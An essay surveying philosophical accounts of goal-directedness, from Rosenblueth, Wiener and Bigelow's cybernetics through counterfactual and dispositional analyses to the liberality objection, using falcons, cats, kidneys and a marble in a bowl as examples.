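# What separates pursuing a goal from settling into a stable end-state

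## Goals, end-states and the behavioural test

A process is goal-directed when it occurs for the sake of some outcome. Philosophers discuss goal-directedness as part of teleology, the study of ends, functions and purposes. Biologists attribute goals to animals, organs and processes of growth. Since the 1940s, engineers and philosophers have also attributed them to machines such as thermostats and homing missiles. It is difficult to say what all these have in common that other things lack.

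Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, uses a hunting falcon as a standard case of pursuing a goal. The bird heads towards nearby prey from wherever it starts in a field, and it adjusts its flight if the prey moves or an obstacle gets in the way. A marble in a bowl behaves in a way that looks similar. It rolls down from any point on the inner side, rocks to and fro, and comes to rest at the bottom, and it returns there if a finger knocks it aside. Yet most people would say that only the falcon has a goal. The question is what makes the two different, and whether anyone can state the difference without already relying on the idea of a purpose.

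A goal here is the outcome for the sake of which a process occurs, and the process is goal-directed whether or not it reaches that outcome. A robust end-state is one that a system would reach or keep across a range of starting conditions and disturbances. The bottom of the bowl is a robust end-state for the marble, and capturing prey is one (within limits) for a competent falcon, so the problem is to find what makes a robust end-state a goal. Some philosophers have looked for the answer in counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if conditions were different, such as "the falcon would have turned left if the pigeon had". Others have looked to essential properties, which a thing must have to be what it is, as a triangle must have three sides but can be any colour.

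### Goals, functions and intentions

The function of a part is what it contributes to some larger system or activity, and a thing can contribute without pursuing anything itself. A coat peg performs a function when people hang coats on it, but Tugby points out in *Teleology* that a peg is far too simple to behave in a goal-directed way. Okasha (2022) says in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are structures, and only activities, processes and the organisms that carry them out can have goals. There can also be a goal without a function. An organism's survival may be its overall goal even if it doesn't contribute to the goal of any larger system.

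When an activity has both a goal and a function, the two can differ. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of freshwater plankton's daily rising and sinking is to keep the light around them at a roughly constant intensity, as experimenters can establish with artificial lamps, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely to be something that varies with light, such as avoiding predators. The goal and the function would still differ, since the plankton respond to the light but benefit from something else.

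A goal is also different from a conscious intention. In his 1977 Dewey Lectures, the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel discussed what he called the intentional view, which models all goal-directedness on an agent who has an outcome in mind and acts to bring it about. He rejected it as a general account because it can't explain the goals of organs, machines, or organisms that lack beliefs and intentions. Another philosopher, Andrew Woodfield, had tried to extend the view to any process that springs from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel replied that nothing in a tadpole turning into a frog is usefully like a desire or a belief. Okasha agrees with Nagel about the tadpole, but he allows that Woodfield's broader suggestion, that people who ascribe goals in biology are partly projecting human psychology, may be defensible.

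Biologists had distinguished goals from intentions earlier. The Scottish marine biologist Russell described organisms as striving towards ends mostly without awareness or foresight in a chapter of his 1945 book, abridged as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (Russell, 2018). His examples include a potato in a dark cellar, which sends out long white shoots as if in search of light.

Most theorists in this tradition do not explain a machine's goal by its designer's intentions, and Tugby sets out their reasons. The designer's intention is not necessary, because a device that came about by accident could still behave like a homing missile. It is not sufficient either, because an engineer may build a weapon that homes in on innocent people the engineer never meant to harm, a case that Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener described in 1950. And an intention is itself directed at an end, so explaining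 the machine's goal by the designer's intention explains one teleological notion by means of another.

### Why a goal is not a cause from the future

Explanations that mention goals can sound as though a later event produced an earlier one. A falcon dives in order to catch a pigeon, and the catch, if there is one, comes after the dive. Nagel thought that teleology had a bad reputation because critics equate it with "the belief that future events are active agents in their own realization", a phrase that *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes.

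This reading cannot be right, because behaviour directed at a goal often fails. Falcons miss their prey, and Russell's salmon leap at a waterfall repeatedly until some of them fall back exhausted. An event that never happens cannot cause anything, so the capture of the pigeon cannot have caused the unsuccessful falcon to dive. A successful dive may be exactly like an unsuccessful one until the last moment, so there is no reason to suppose that successful dives have a future cause either. Tugby makes the same argument about functions, since a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. Whatever makes it true that a process has a goal must therefore be compatible with the process never reaching it. An intention would meet this requirement because it exists before the act, but for the reasons above it cannot be the general answer.

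### The behavioural account

The best-known attempt at a general answer came from engineering. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces it to the wartime work of the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that reduce the gap between their present state and another. Wiener and Bigelow published the idea during the war with the physiologist Rosenblueth.

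In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed to study any object, living or not, through its output and the relation of that output to its input, leaving aside its internal structure. They called behaviour active if the object is itself the source of the energy, and passive if the energy comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws a stone. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague and relied on examples to clarify it. A clock is orderly, and its maker had a purpose in building it, but its movement does not tend towards any particular final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but reaching a target is not intrinsic to how it works,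 since anyone can fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is intrinsically purposeful.

Negative feedback guides the torpedo. Feedback occurs when some of a machine's output returns to it as input. In positive feedback, the returning signal adds to the original one, as in certain amplifiers. In negative feedback, behaviour depends at each moment on the margin of error, which is the difference between the object's present state and the final state, and the signal restrains output that would otherwise carry the object past the goal. A thermostat that stops the heating above a set temperature works this way. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. They excluded a snake's strike at a frog because the movement is too fast for signals from the frog to correct it on the way. They also described a machine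 that follows a moving light, overshoots, swings back too far and misses in wider and wider oscillations, so they knew that feedback does not guarantee success. Later critics raised missed goals as an objection.

The 1943 definition does not require a cause that comes later than its effect. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that teleology was discredited chiefly because people had defined it to imply such a cause, and that when they rejected this useless notion they also discarded the useful notion of purpose.

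Russell, writing two years later, focused less on feedback than on the overall pattern of what organisms do. He listed several marks of goal-directed activity. Action normally stops when the organism reaches the goal, and usually continues if it does not. If one method fails, the organism may try others, and where several methods normally work together, more of one can make up for a lack of another. Organisms can reach the same goal in different ways and from different starting points, so the end-state is more constant than the route. Conditions limit the activity without determining it. An overturned beetle illustrates the first mark. It struggles until it is upright, but it also stops if given an object to cling to. Wound-healing illustrates compensation. A wound closes partly because the tissue beneath it contracts and partly because new skin cells spread over it. If an experimenter prevents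 one of these, the other speeds up and the wound heals in the normal time.

Russell believed that this directiveness was basic to life and that no inorganic system shared it. Most of the philosophers who adopted his criteria wanted to show that inorganic systems could be goal-directed too. Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), sought a single account that covered human agents, organisms without intentions and inanimate systems. R. B. Braithwaite in 1953 and Nagel in 1961 and 1977 developed the idea further. Nagel called it the "system-property" view, because it explains goal-directedness by how a system's parts are organized, and others call it the cybernetic theory. All versions share a core claim, which can be called the behavioural account, that being goal-directed consists in plastic and persistent behaviour.

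### Plasticity and persistence

Tugby defines a system as plastic with respect to an outcome if and only if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. The system is persistent with respect to an outcome if and only if it compensates for internal or external disturbances, within a certain range, by making changes that keep it on a causal path to the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system made no such changes. A swerve by the pigeon is therefore a disturbance, but a light breeze that leaves the falcon on course for its prey without any correction is not. For Braithwaite, different "initial positions" could mean different environments as well as different places within one.

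In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau restates the account in terms of forces before criticising it. Deflecting forces push a system away from its supposed goal state, and restoring forces bring it back. The behaviour is plastic if the restoring forces can vary in strength and direction, and persistent if, within limits, they eventually balance the deflecting forces. It is enough for the system to oscillate around the goal state or get ever closer to it.

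Nagel's 1961 version is more formal. Suppose that a system *S* is in a state *G*, which causally depends on several variables, each the state of one part of *S*. A change in one variable is a "primary variation" if it would take *S* out of *G* while the others stayed the same. *S* is "directively organized" towards *G* if, when a primary variation occurs, its parts change so that *S* later returns to *G*, or at least tends towards it. Adding one more variable accounts for changes in the surroundings. The definition does not specify the mechanism that produces the compensating changes, but Nagel required the variables to be independent of one another, to exclude simple physical cases. He also required *G* to be distinctive of the system rather than accidental.

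Goal-directedness comes in degrees, because the range of primary variations a system can compensate for may be wide or narrow. Nagel, Braithwaite, and Rosenblueth and Wiener all declined to set a minimum number of disturbances that a system must compensate for to count as goal-directed.

Much of the appeal of these definitions was that none of them uses the word "purpose" or an equivalent. If they are correct, a biologist can still truthfully say that the falcon dives in order to catch prey, but a pattern of ordinary causes and effects makes the statement true. Nagel held that explanations by goals and mechanistic explanations then differ only in emphasis, with the first dwelling on the end of a process and the second on the conditions that start it. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, a former student of Nagel's, saw the unity of science as the main result. In his review of Nagel's *Teleology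 Revisited*, he said that explanations of goal-directed processes in biology turn out to have in principle the same structure as explanations in physics (Suppes 1980). Nagel also held that an item has a function by contributing to a system's goal, so on his view functions could be explained in the same way. Shivering, for example, has the function of helping to keep the human body at 37°C, and if that goal consists only of plastic and persistent behaviour, the function contains nothing irreducibly purposive either.

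The definitions also suggested a test. An observer can put a system in varied surroundings, interfere with it and see whether it still reaches the same state, without examining its inner workings. Nagel thought this was important. He rejected the biologist Ernst Mayr's rival view, that a goal-directed process is one controlled by an inner program (above all a genetic one), partly because people judge that a process has a goal without ever observing the program. Suppes agreed with Nagel. Okasha objects that Nagel confused how people recognise a goal-directed process with what makes it goal-directed. The objection is sound, because plastic and persistent behaviour could be excellent evidence of a goal even if having a goal consisted in something else.

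### The water in the blood

The water concentration of mammals' blood stays at about 90%. In Bedau's description, the kidneys and muscles keep it there. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, each at a rate that depends on how much water the blood contains. When the animal drinks, the concentration rises, so the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release it more slowly, which brings the concentration back down. When the animal sweats, the concentration falls and both rates change in the opposite direction.

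The system is plastic because it reaches 90% from above and from below, and through changes in the kidneys or the muscles. Testing for persistence means asking what would have happened without compensation. If the kidneys and muscles had continued at their old rates after the drink, the blood would have stayed too watery. The drink was therefore a disturbance, and the change in the two rates compensated for it, with the right direction and size to correct the deviation.

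Nagel's scheme also covers disturbances that start inside the system. Let *A* be the kidneys, *B* the muscles and *G* a water concentration near 90%, and suppose the kidneys slow down a little. If the muscles kept working as before, water would build up, so the slowing is a primary variation. But the muscles respond to the rising concentration by releasing less water, and the system tends back towards *G*. This compensation has limits, and if the organs break down, the concentration will drift.

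The goal here is a steady concentration, and one function of the kidneys is to help maintain it. This involves no intention, because the animal doesn't need to know anything about its blood. The description refers only to concentrations, rates and what would happen to them, as defenders of the behavioural account wanted.

### Admitting too much and admitting too little

An account of goal-directedness can be too broad, ascribing goals to things that have none, or too narrow, denying them to things that have them. Nagel objected that the intentional view is too narrow because it leaves out tadpoles and kidneys. He argued that Mayr's program view has both faults. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 2012) reports his argument that the view is too broad because it includes the knee-jerk reflex, which is controlled by a program but lacks the persistence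 that a goal-directed process must have. Nagel also argued that Mayr's way of excluding merely automatic processes would, if applied consistently, exclude the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to keep.

The same two tests apply to the behavioural account. It seems to admit too much, because the marble, which returns to the bottom of its bowl from every side, would count as pursuing a goal. It also seems to admit too little, because a hunter that never catches anything would be excluded.

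Both tests depend on prior agreement about which systems have goals, and that agreement is incomplete. Mayr classed the clock as goal-directed, although Rosenblueth and colleagues had excluded it. In a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes, Nagel recalled that before Newton people took even the fall of heavy bodies and the rising of smoke to be goal-directed, and he left open whether the line between systems with and without goals always has an objective basis. Okasha observes that Nagel and Mayr nevertheless treated their own verdicts, apart from a few problem cases, as the data that a theory must fit, and he doubts that they were entitled to. Some verdicts deserve more trust than others. Because experts disagree about the clock, an unexpected answer about it is only weak evidence against an account, but an account that denied the hunting falcon a goal would be hard to recognise as an account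 of goals.

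## Defining goals by what a system would do

The behavioural account requires plastic and persistent behaviour, but a system can have a goal without showing either. In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Most people would say the cat is trying to catch a mouse, but an observer sees it only crouch, without chasing anything or correcting its behaviour.

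Scheffler traced the difficulty to how behavioural theorists assign goals. Tugby reports in *The property of goal-directedness* that Scheffler thought they could do so only by observing when similar behaviour had occurred in the past. They watch many trials, see systems of one kind reach the same outcome despite disturbances, and call that outcome the goal. Another critic, Lowell Nissen, described such accounts as theories of "trial and success". These theories offer no way to identify goals that a system rarely or never reaches.

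Some goals cannot be reached because their object does not exist. In *Teleology*, Tugby mentions scientists who search for a chemical element with no hope of finding it. If the element does not exist, no causal path leads to its discovery, let alone several, so the search cannot be plastic with respect to that outcome. Requiring negative feedback makes the problem worse. Nissen and the philosopher of biology Justin Garson both remark that a feedback system arguably must, by definition, receive signals from its target, and a nonexistent target cannot send any.

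A behavioural theorist could drop the requirement that the system reaches the outcome. Scheffler considered this move on Braithwaite's behalf and objected that it leaves too many candidate goals. A cat's crouching fits the hypothesis that it is after a bird as well as the hypothesis that it is after a mouse. Tugby adds the example of his baby son crying at night while his parents are too deeply asleep to come. The baby may have been crying for milk, for play or for a cuddle. If behaviour alone determines a system's goal, and the behaviour is the same on all three hypotheses, then nothing makes one of them true rather than another, so the problem is not just that the parents don't know which is true.

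Defenders of the behavioural account cannot use the baby's wants to settle the matter, because they set out to explain goals without relying on wants or intentions. Some have added an internal representation of the goal to the account. Others appeal to what the system would have done if things had gone differently.

### The counterfactual schema

The behavioural account can define a goal by what a system would do if circumstances were different. If a mouse had come out of the hole, the cat would have pounced on it, and if the mouse had run, the cat would have chased it. Scheffler also described a dog that is shut in a cave and paws at a door that never opens, but would have left if it had. Woodfield, who did not hold the behavioural account, saw in 1976 that such counterfactuals were the obvious way to rescue it. Some of its defenders had already used them. Sommerhoff defined his central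 notions in counterfactual terms, and Nagel said that the kidneys, muscles and skin would have changed their activity if the blood had contained more or less water. Such statements can be true of an animal even if something stops its blood from ever reaching the right concentration.

The counterfactual account can be written as a schema. Let *S* be a system, *E* an outcome, *I* a set of starting conditions and *D* a set of disturbances, including the case in which nothing disturbs the system. Then:

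A system *S* is directed at an end-state *E* if and only if it would reach or keep *E* from any starting condition in the set *I* and under any disturbance in the set *D*.

In symbols, the right-hand side is ∀*i*∈*I* ∀*d*∈*D* ((*i* ∧ *d*) □→ *E*), where "□→" means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". The set *I* captures plasticity and *D* captures persistence. For the cat, *I* contains conditions in which a mouse comes out of the hole, and *D* contains the ways the mouse might dodge. None of the terms refers to a purpose, so the schema keeps the main attraction of the behavioural account.

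Under the schema, whether a system is directed at a goal depends on which *I* and *D* someone chooses. If *I* contains every position in a field and *D* contains the ordinary swerves of a pigeon, a very good falcon may be directed at catching the pigeon. If *D* also contains thick fog and a pigeon that reaches a hole in a wall, no falcon is directed at catching it. If *I* contains a single condition and *D* contains only the absence of disturbance, even a thrown stone is directed at the window it would hit.

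The choice also determines how well the account handles missed goals. The cat is an easy case because no mouse appeared, so the actual conditions lie outside *I*. Suppose instead that a falcon dives at a pigeon on an ordinary day and misses. If the conditions of that dive belong to the two sets, then one of the required counterfactuals is false, because its "if" part is true and its "would" part is false. The account then implies that the falcon did not have the goal of catching the pigeon. To avoid this result, a defender has to exclude from the sets whatever made the falcon miss, and give a reason for the exclusion other than the miss itself.

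A weaker definition, requiring only that the cat would *pursue* the mouse whether or not it would catch it, is circular, because to pursue something is already to have it as a goal. Requiring that the cat would reduce its distance from the mouse avoids this problem, but a cat may lie still for minutes or back away before it springs. Nagel's talk of "tending towards" the goal state raises a similar question about what counts as tending.

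Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, gives a definition closely related to the schema. A thing's goal is to reach a state *G* if and only if it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach *G*. He takes plasticity to require that the thing reach *G* from a wide variety of starting points, so that moderate changes at the start make virtually no difference at the end. His example is a rat in a maze with food at the centre. The rat finds the food from any entrance, and if someone blocks a passage, it takes another. Because the definition appeals to a disposition, it is a counterfactual account only if dispositions can be explained by counterfactuals. (Kodaj's "spooky" teleology adds that the disposition is irreducible, which brings it close to theories of powers.) The phrases "wide variety" and "moderate changes" correspond to *I* in the schema, but the definition doesn't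 specify how wide or how moderate.

Counting starting conditions doesn't settle that because, as Woodfield pointed out, anyone can multiply them by describing them more finely. Kodaj illustrates the objection with a defective rat that finds the food from only one starting state and wanders aimlessly from hundreds of others. The rat also finds the food from a second state that differs from the first by a single molecule, and repeating this step yields as many successful starting states as one likes. Kodaj replies that the start and the end must be described at the same level of detail. At the level of single molecules, the rat no longer ends up in the same state each time. At the coarser level, where "eating the food" is one state, the rat has one successful start and hundreds of unsuccessful ones.

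A different problem arises when nothing could count as a disturbance. Nothing shields the Earth from the Sun's gravity, so if *D* had to contain obstacles to gravitational attraction, it would be empty, and any statement about every member of an empty set is automatically true. Kodaj compares such a statement to the claim that all unicorns love jazz. He therefore requires that a goal-directed thing be non-vacuously plastic and persistent. This reasonable requirement puts a lower limit on *D*. The upper limit is a harder problem, and the literature on dispositions is the best guide to it.

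### Finks

A disposition is a property, such as fragility or solubility, tied to what its bearer does under certain conditions. Like a goal, it may never be realized. Kroll (2017), in *Teleological Dispositions*, describes a vase that is disposed to break when struck but melts instead, and a lump of salt that is disposed to dissolve in water but gets used up in making hydrochloric acid. He draws from such cases the intuitions that dispositions are in some way directed and that they have some connection with conditional statements. On the simplest account of that connection, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way if it underwent the stimulus. The vase was fragile, on this account, because it would have broken if someone had struck it.

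In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin produced a counterexample to this simple analysis. On this analysis, a wire is live if and only if electric current would flow into a conductor that touched it. Martin imagined a machine, the electro-fink, that cuts off the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. While nothing touches the wire, it is live, even though current would not flow into a conductor that touched it. Philosophers now use the word "fink" for anything that removes a disposition just when the test for it begins.

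Tugby shows that the same thing can happen to the cat. Suppose that as soon as a mouse appeared, the owner would offer the cat salmon, which it much prefers. The cat would lose interest in the mouse and eat the salmon. So the cat would not catch a mouse if one came out, even though it is crouching there in order to catch one.

Critics of the behavioural account had found cases of this kind before Martin did. Writing about Nagel in 1981, Nissen imagined a person who really wants to unlock a door but would give up after seeing that the lock looked intimidating, and another who wants to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle at the first attempt. Tugby uses Scheffler's dog to develop another of Nissen's criticisms. If there were a deep freeze outside the cave, the dog would feel the cold on its nose when the door opened and decide to stay in. That counterfactual would imply that the dog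 was pawing at the door in order to stay where it was.

The goal does change in these cases, but this supports the critic's objection rather than answering it. The cat had the goal until the mouse appeared, and the test that should have revealed the goal would have eliminated it. A defender also cannot add "provided that the goal does not change" to the schema, because the schema was supposed to explain what it is to have a goal.

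### Holding the system fixed

David Lewis proposed a revised analysis of dispositions in 1997. Finks generally work by changing the thing they act on, as the electro-fink does when it makes a live wire dead. Lewis therefore considered what would happen if the thing kept the intrinsic property responsible for its disposition, which he called the causal basis, for long enough to respond. Roughly, a thing is disposed at a time *t* to respond to a stimulus if and only if it has some intrinsic property *B* at *t* such that, if it underwent the stimulus at *t* and kept *B* until a later time *t′*, the stimulus and *B* would together cause the response. The wire counts as live because it would carry a current if it stayed as it was while the conductor touched it.

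Tugby adapts the repair to the cat. The crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse that appeared at *t*, by persistent means as required, if it kept certain psychological and physical properties until *t′*. The salmon no longer matters, because it changes the psychological properties that the condition holds fixed. This requirement also handles the weightlifter, who would lift the weight if the muscle stayed whole, and the person who would become discouraged on seeing the lock.

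It is less clear which properties to hold fixed. If the defender names the cat's desire for a mouse, the definition explains one goal-like state by another. Naming a purely physical state of the cat's brain avoids this circularity, but somebody has to find that state. Unlike a fragile vase, goal-directed systems also compensate for disturbances by changing internally, so not all of their properties can be held fixed. If the kidneys had to keep removing water at a fixed rate, for instance, they could not regulate the blood. The rate must be free to vary, while the organisation that links it to the blood's water concentration stays the same. Separating what must stay fixed from what may vary is straightforward for a thermostat. It is much harder for a hunting cat, because its plans and moods change from second to second and it is hard to say which changes belong to the pursuit and which would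 end it.

### Antidotes

Even if the line can be drawn, Lewis's clause does not exclude interference that leaves the system itself unchanged. Alexander Bird raised this objection in 1998 and called such interference an antidote. In his example, a uranium pile above a certain critical mass is disposed to undergo a devastating chain reaction. Boron rods inserted in the pile prevent the reaction by absorbing radiation, without altering the uranium's intrinsic properties. The causal basis remains and the stimulus occurs, but there is no chain reaction.

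The matching case for goals comes from Douglas Ehring, who in 1984 described a bird of prey that aims to kill but systematically misses, so that it generally only wounds its prey. Tugby turns this into an antidote by supposing that the prey around the bird cast unusual shadows that disorientate it. The shadows don't change the bird's body or appetite, but however long it keeps its intrinsic properties, it will not kill the prey it attacks there. The amended schema therefore again wrongly implies that killing is not its goal.

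Besides missing a goal that Ehring's bird has, the behavioural standard credits the bird with one it does not have. The bird attacks from different starting points, follows its prey when the prey dodges, and ends each attack by wounding it, so by this standard wounding looks like its goal.

### Mimickers

Philosophers who discuss dispositions call this second kind of error mimicry. In Lewis's standard example, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but striking it makes a noise that a bystander, the Hater of Styrofoam, cannot stand, so he comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if someone struck it, yet it lacks fragility, the disposition that this counterfactual was supposed to define.

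Scheffler's cat, crouching at a mousehole, would go after a mouse that came out, but it would just as reliably go after a bowl of cream if one were within range. If the counterfactual about the mouse makes catching a mouse the goal of the crouching, then the counterfactual about the cream seems to make drinking cream its goal too. Scheffler used the cat to show that actual behaviour fits too many goals, but the same problem arises for counterfactual behaviour.

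The parallel with the styrofoam dish is imperfect. The dish would break because of what a bystander would do, so a theorist could exclude it by requiring that the thing's own workings produce the outcome. That requirement would not exclude the cream, since the cat would reach it by its own efforts and would follow the bowl if somebody moved it. The cat has a standing tendency to seek both cream and mice, but Scheffler asked what it is seeking *now*, by crouching in that spot. The schema describes the system *S* as a whole and has no term for the particular behaviour whose goal is in question.

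A defender could add counterfactuals about when the behaviour would have occurred. The cat would not have crouched by the hole without some sign of mice in it, but removing all the cream from the house would have made no difference. These counterfactuals favour the mouse as the goal, even though counterfactuals about where the behaviour would have ended do not. This answers Scheffler's example, but if faint scratching behind the wall drew the cat to the hole, the crouching also depends on the scratching, and nobody thinks the cat's goal is to obtain a sound. The added counterfactuals narrow the candidates, but the account still needs a further condition to separate a goal from the cue that triggers its pursuit.

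### Excluding obstacles

A simpler repair would handle both finks and antidotes by restricting the schema to conditions in which nothing interferes. Woodfield wrote such a clause while considering what Braithwaite could say: the behaviour would have ended in the goal state if certain obstacles had been absent. He also counted the absence of something essential as an obstacle, so the clause covers the missing mouse as well as the salmon and the shadows.

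The definition then depends on what counts as an obstacle, and Tugby argues that there is no good way to specify this. A list of everything that could frustrate the cat would be endless. Defining an obstacle as whatever would prevent the outcome makes the clause trivial, because it then means only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it.

Suppose *D* is chosen to contain all and only the circumstances in which *S* would reach *E*. Then *S* would reach *E* in every circumstance in *D*, whatever *S* and *E* are, so the schema counts any system as directed at any end-state. The cat is directed at catching a bird because it would catch one if there were a bird and nothing hindered it, but a coat peg is likewise directed at lying on the floor, because it would end up there in every circumstance in which it came loose and fell.

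Replacing "no obstacles" with "ideal conditions" or "ordinary conditions" does not obviously help. Tugby objects in *Teleology* that deciding which conditions are ideal already requires some idea of the dog's goal. One could say that the dog would go through the open door under ideal conditions, and that severe cold outside the cave is not ideal. But if the dog wanted to cool down, the cold would be ideal. "Ordinary" is less plainly circular if it means the conditions that members of the species usually meet, but those conditions can be bad. Ehring's bird, for example, might belong to a species whose prey nearly always casts confusing shadows.

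A range defined in independent terms would avoid both complaints. An experimenter can specify that the prey is within 200 metres and the wind is below a certain speed, then observe what the falcon does. Such a range is finite and not trivial, which is enough for research on falcons. But the figures look arbitrary as part of a definition of having a goal, and every other kind of system would need different ones.

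### How many conditions are enough

The finks and antidotes are so damaging partly because the schema requires success under *every* condition in the two sets, so one failure refutes it. In 2008 David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed a less demanding analysis of dispositions. On their account, a thing is disposed to respond in certain circumstances if and only if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the cases where those circumstances obtain. A fragile glass might survive a drop because it lands on a cushion or a friend catches it, but it is still fragile because it would break in enough of the other cases. Tugby considers this one of the more promising recent proposals.

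On this proposal, the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch one in a suitable proportion of the cases in which a mouse appears. An owner with salmon turns up in few of these cases, so the fink poses little problem for the proposal. The same is true of shadows that disorientate a bird of prey, provided that they are rare among the cases considered.

Tugby mentions that Barbara Vetter (2011) raised several problems for the analysis, including another worry about triviality. Such a worry could easily arise over the word "suitable". If a proportion is suitable whenever it gives the right answer, the analysis cannot be wrong and explains nothing. A fixed proportion is hard to set for goals, because animals pursue many things they seldom get. A young falcon that would catch one pigeon in fifty is still hunting pigeons. A threshold of one in fifty would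 include the falcon's hunting, but also many outcomes that things occasionally reach by luck. There are also infinitely many possible cases, so a proportion makes sense only if some cases carry more weight than others, and assigning the weights raises the old question about *I* and *D* in a new form. Nor does the proposal solve the problem of the cream, which the cat would drink in nearly every case in which there was some.

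A still weaker definition would require success under only *some* disturbances, rather than all of them or a certain proportion. Changes that need no compensation would not count, since otherwise the definition would be trivial. On this version, the cat is directed at catching a mouse if, for some range of ways the mouse could dodge, this cat would adjust and catch it but a cat that did not adjust would miss. The definition is close to Nagel's of 1961, allows for degrees as his did, and avoids several of the objections. Finks and antidotes are not counterexamples because they lie outside the range. The coat peg does not count as goal-directed because it makes no adjustments when something threatens to keep it off the floor.

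Relaxing the schema makes it less likely to miss an achievable goal but more likely to ascribe goals where there are none. The cat would also adjust to a moving bowl of cream, and Ehring's bird would adjust in order to wound. A physical system that merely returns to equilibrium, such as the marble in its bowl, may also meet the condition, depending on what counts as an adjustment. The relaxed schema also leaves out goals that nothing could ever reach. Mathematicians have proved that squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible, so someone who tries to do it would not succeed under any conditions, however remote.

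### Counterfactuals as evidence

Tugby thinks there is a deeper problem than the counterexamples. Even a formula that always gave the right verdict would leave open what makes the counterfactuals true. Something about the dog or its surroundings must make it true that the dog would go through the door if it opened, and the natural answer is that the dog wants to get out. But if the goal explains the counterfactual, the goal cannot also consist in the counterfactual. Tugby compares this to the dilemma in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

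The objection is stronger for the dog than for simpler systems. The kidneys would have removed water faster after a drink because of how their tissue responds to the concentration of the blood. A physiologist can describe this response without using the word "goal", and an engineer can do the same for a thermostat. A reductionist will expect a similar but far longer description of the dog's nervous system to exist. Tugby doubts that such a description can avoid goals altogether, but he does not claim to have shown that it is impossible. He also presents the long run of amended analyses and new counterexamples as a reason to consider other approaches, not as proof that every counterfactual analysis must fail. One alternative is to treat goal-directedness as an irreducible power that makes the counterfactuals true.

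A defender of the counterfactual approach can accept all of this and still treat counterfactuals as evidence that a system has a goal. One electro-fink refutes a definition, because a definition has to hold in every possible case, but evidence can have exceptions. An electrician who touches a wire with a tester and sees no current has good reason to think the wire is dead, because electro-finks are very rare, even though one would give the same result. Tugby himself allows in *Teleology* that patterns of behaviour and counterfactual truths may be evidence of goal-directedness without constituting it.

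Most of the counterexamples, when treated as evidence, suggest further tests. An observer who suspects that the salmon distracted the cat can put the salmon away and release another mouse. Someone who wonders whether Ehring's bird means to wound or to kill can change the lighting, and if the bird then kills its prey, the shadows caused its earlier failure to kill. Kodaj uses the same method against another of Scheffler's objections, that anything which always accompanies a goal will also look like a goal. A rat in the maze may always defecate after it feeds, so every route that leads to the food also leads to defecation. But an experimenter can prevent the defecation and see that the rat still goes to the food. When two outcomes cannot be separated because one is part of the other, Kodaj accepts both as part of the goal. He treats things that accompany everything the rat does, such as its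 heartbeat, as background conditions.

These tests work best when the observer has a short list of plausible goals, such as food versus defecation or killing versus wounding. They do not show that a system has any goal, since a marble would give equally regular results. To take the results as evidence for one goal over another, the observer must already assume that the system pursues goals.

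## The liberality objection: marbles, pendulums and a stick pinned in a river

A marble in a bowl gives experimental results as regular as a rat's, so an account that defines goals by such results has to grant the marble a goal. According to the liberality objection, the account is mistaken because it ascribes goals to things that have none. Tugby calls this fault overbreadth. The objection is almost as old as the behavioural account. The philosopher Richard Taylor discussed a pendulum in 1950, and Nagel discussed a pendulum in 1961 and a ball in a bowl in 1977. They were writing mostly about what systems actually do. Defining goals by what a system *would* do doesn't remove the difficulty, because the paths a marble might have taken are as regular as the ones it takes.

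### The marble by numbers

Suppose a marble lies in a shallow bowl of syrup, thick enough that it sinks back to the bottom without rocking. Let *x* be its distance from the bottom in centimetres, positive on the right and negative on the left, and let its position after *t* seconds be

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ · e^(−*t*/2),

where *x*₀ is the starting position. The marble never quite arrives, but it comes within 0.1 cm of the bottom after 2 ln(|*x*₀|/0.1) seconds. From 8 cm on the right that takes 2 ln 80, or about 8.8 seconds. From 5 cm on the left it takes 2 ln 50, or about 7.8 seconds. Doubling the starting distance adds only 1.4 seconds. The marble reaches the same place from different starting points, so it is plastic with respect to being at the bottom.

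A nudge only restarts the decay. Four seconds after its release at 8 cm, the marble is 1.1 cm from the bottom. If a finger then pushes it to 6 cm on the left, the formula applies again with −6 in place of 8, and the marble is within 0.1 cm of the bottom about 8.2 seconds after the push.

Persistence requires compensation as well as eventual arrival, and the marble seems to compensate. The formula gives its velocity at any moment as −*x*/2. Just before the nudge, it was moving left at about 0.5 cm per second. If it had kept that velocity after being nudged to the left side, it would have moved further from the bottom. Instead it moved right at 3 cm per second. This change in velocity tends to undo the displacement, and it is larger when the displacement is larger.

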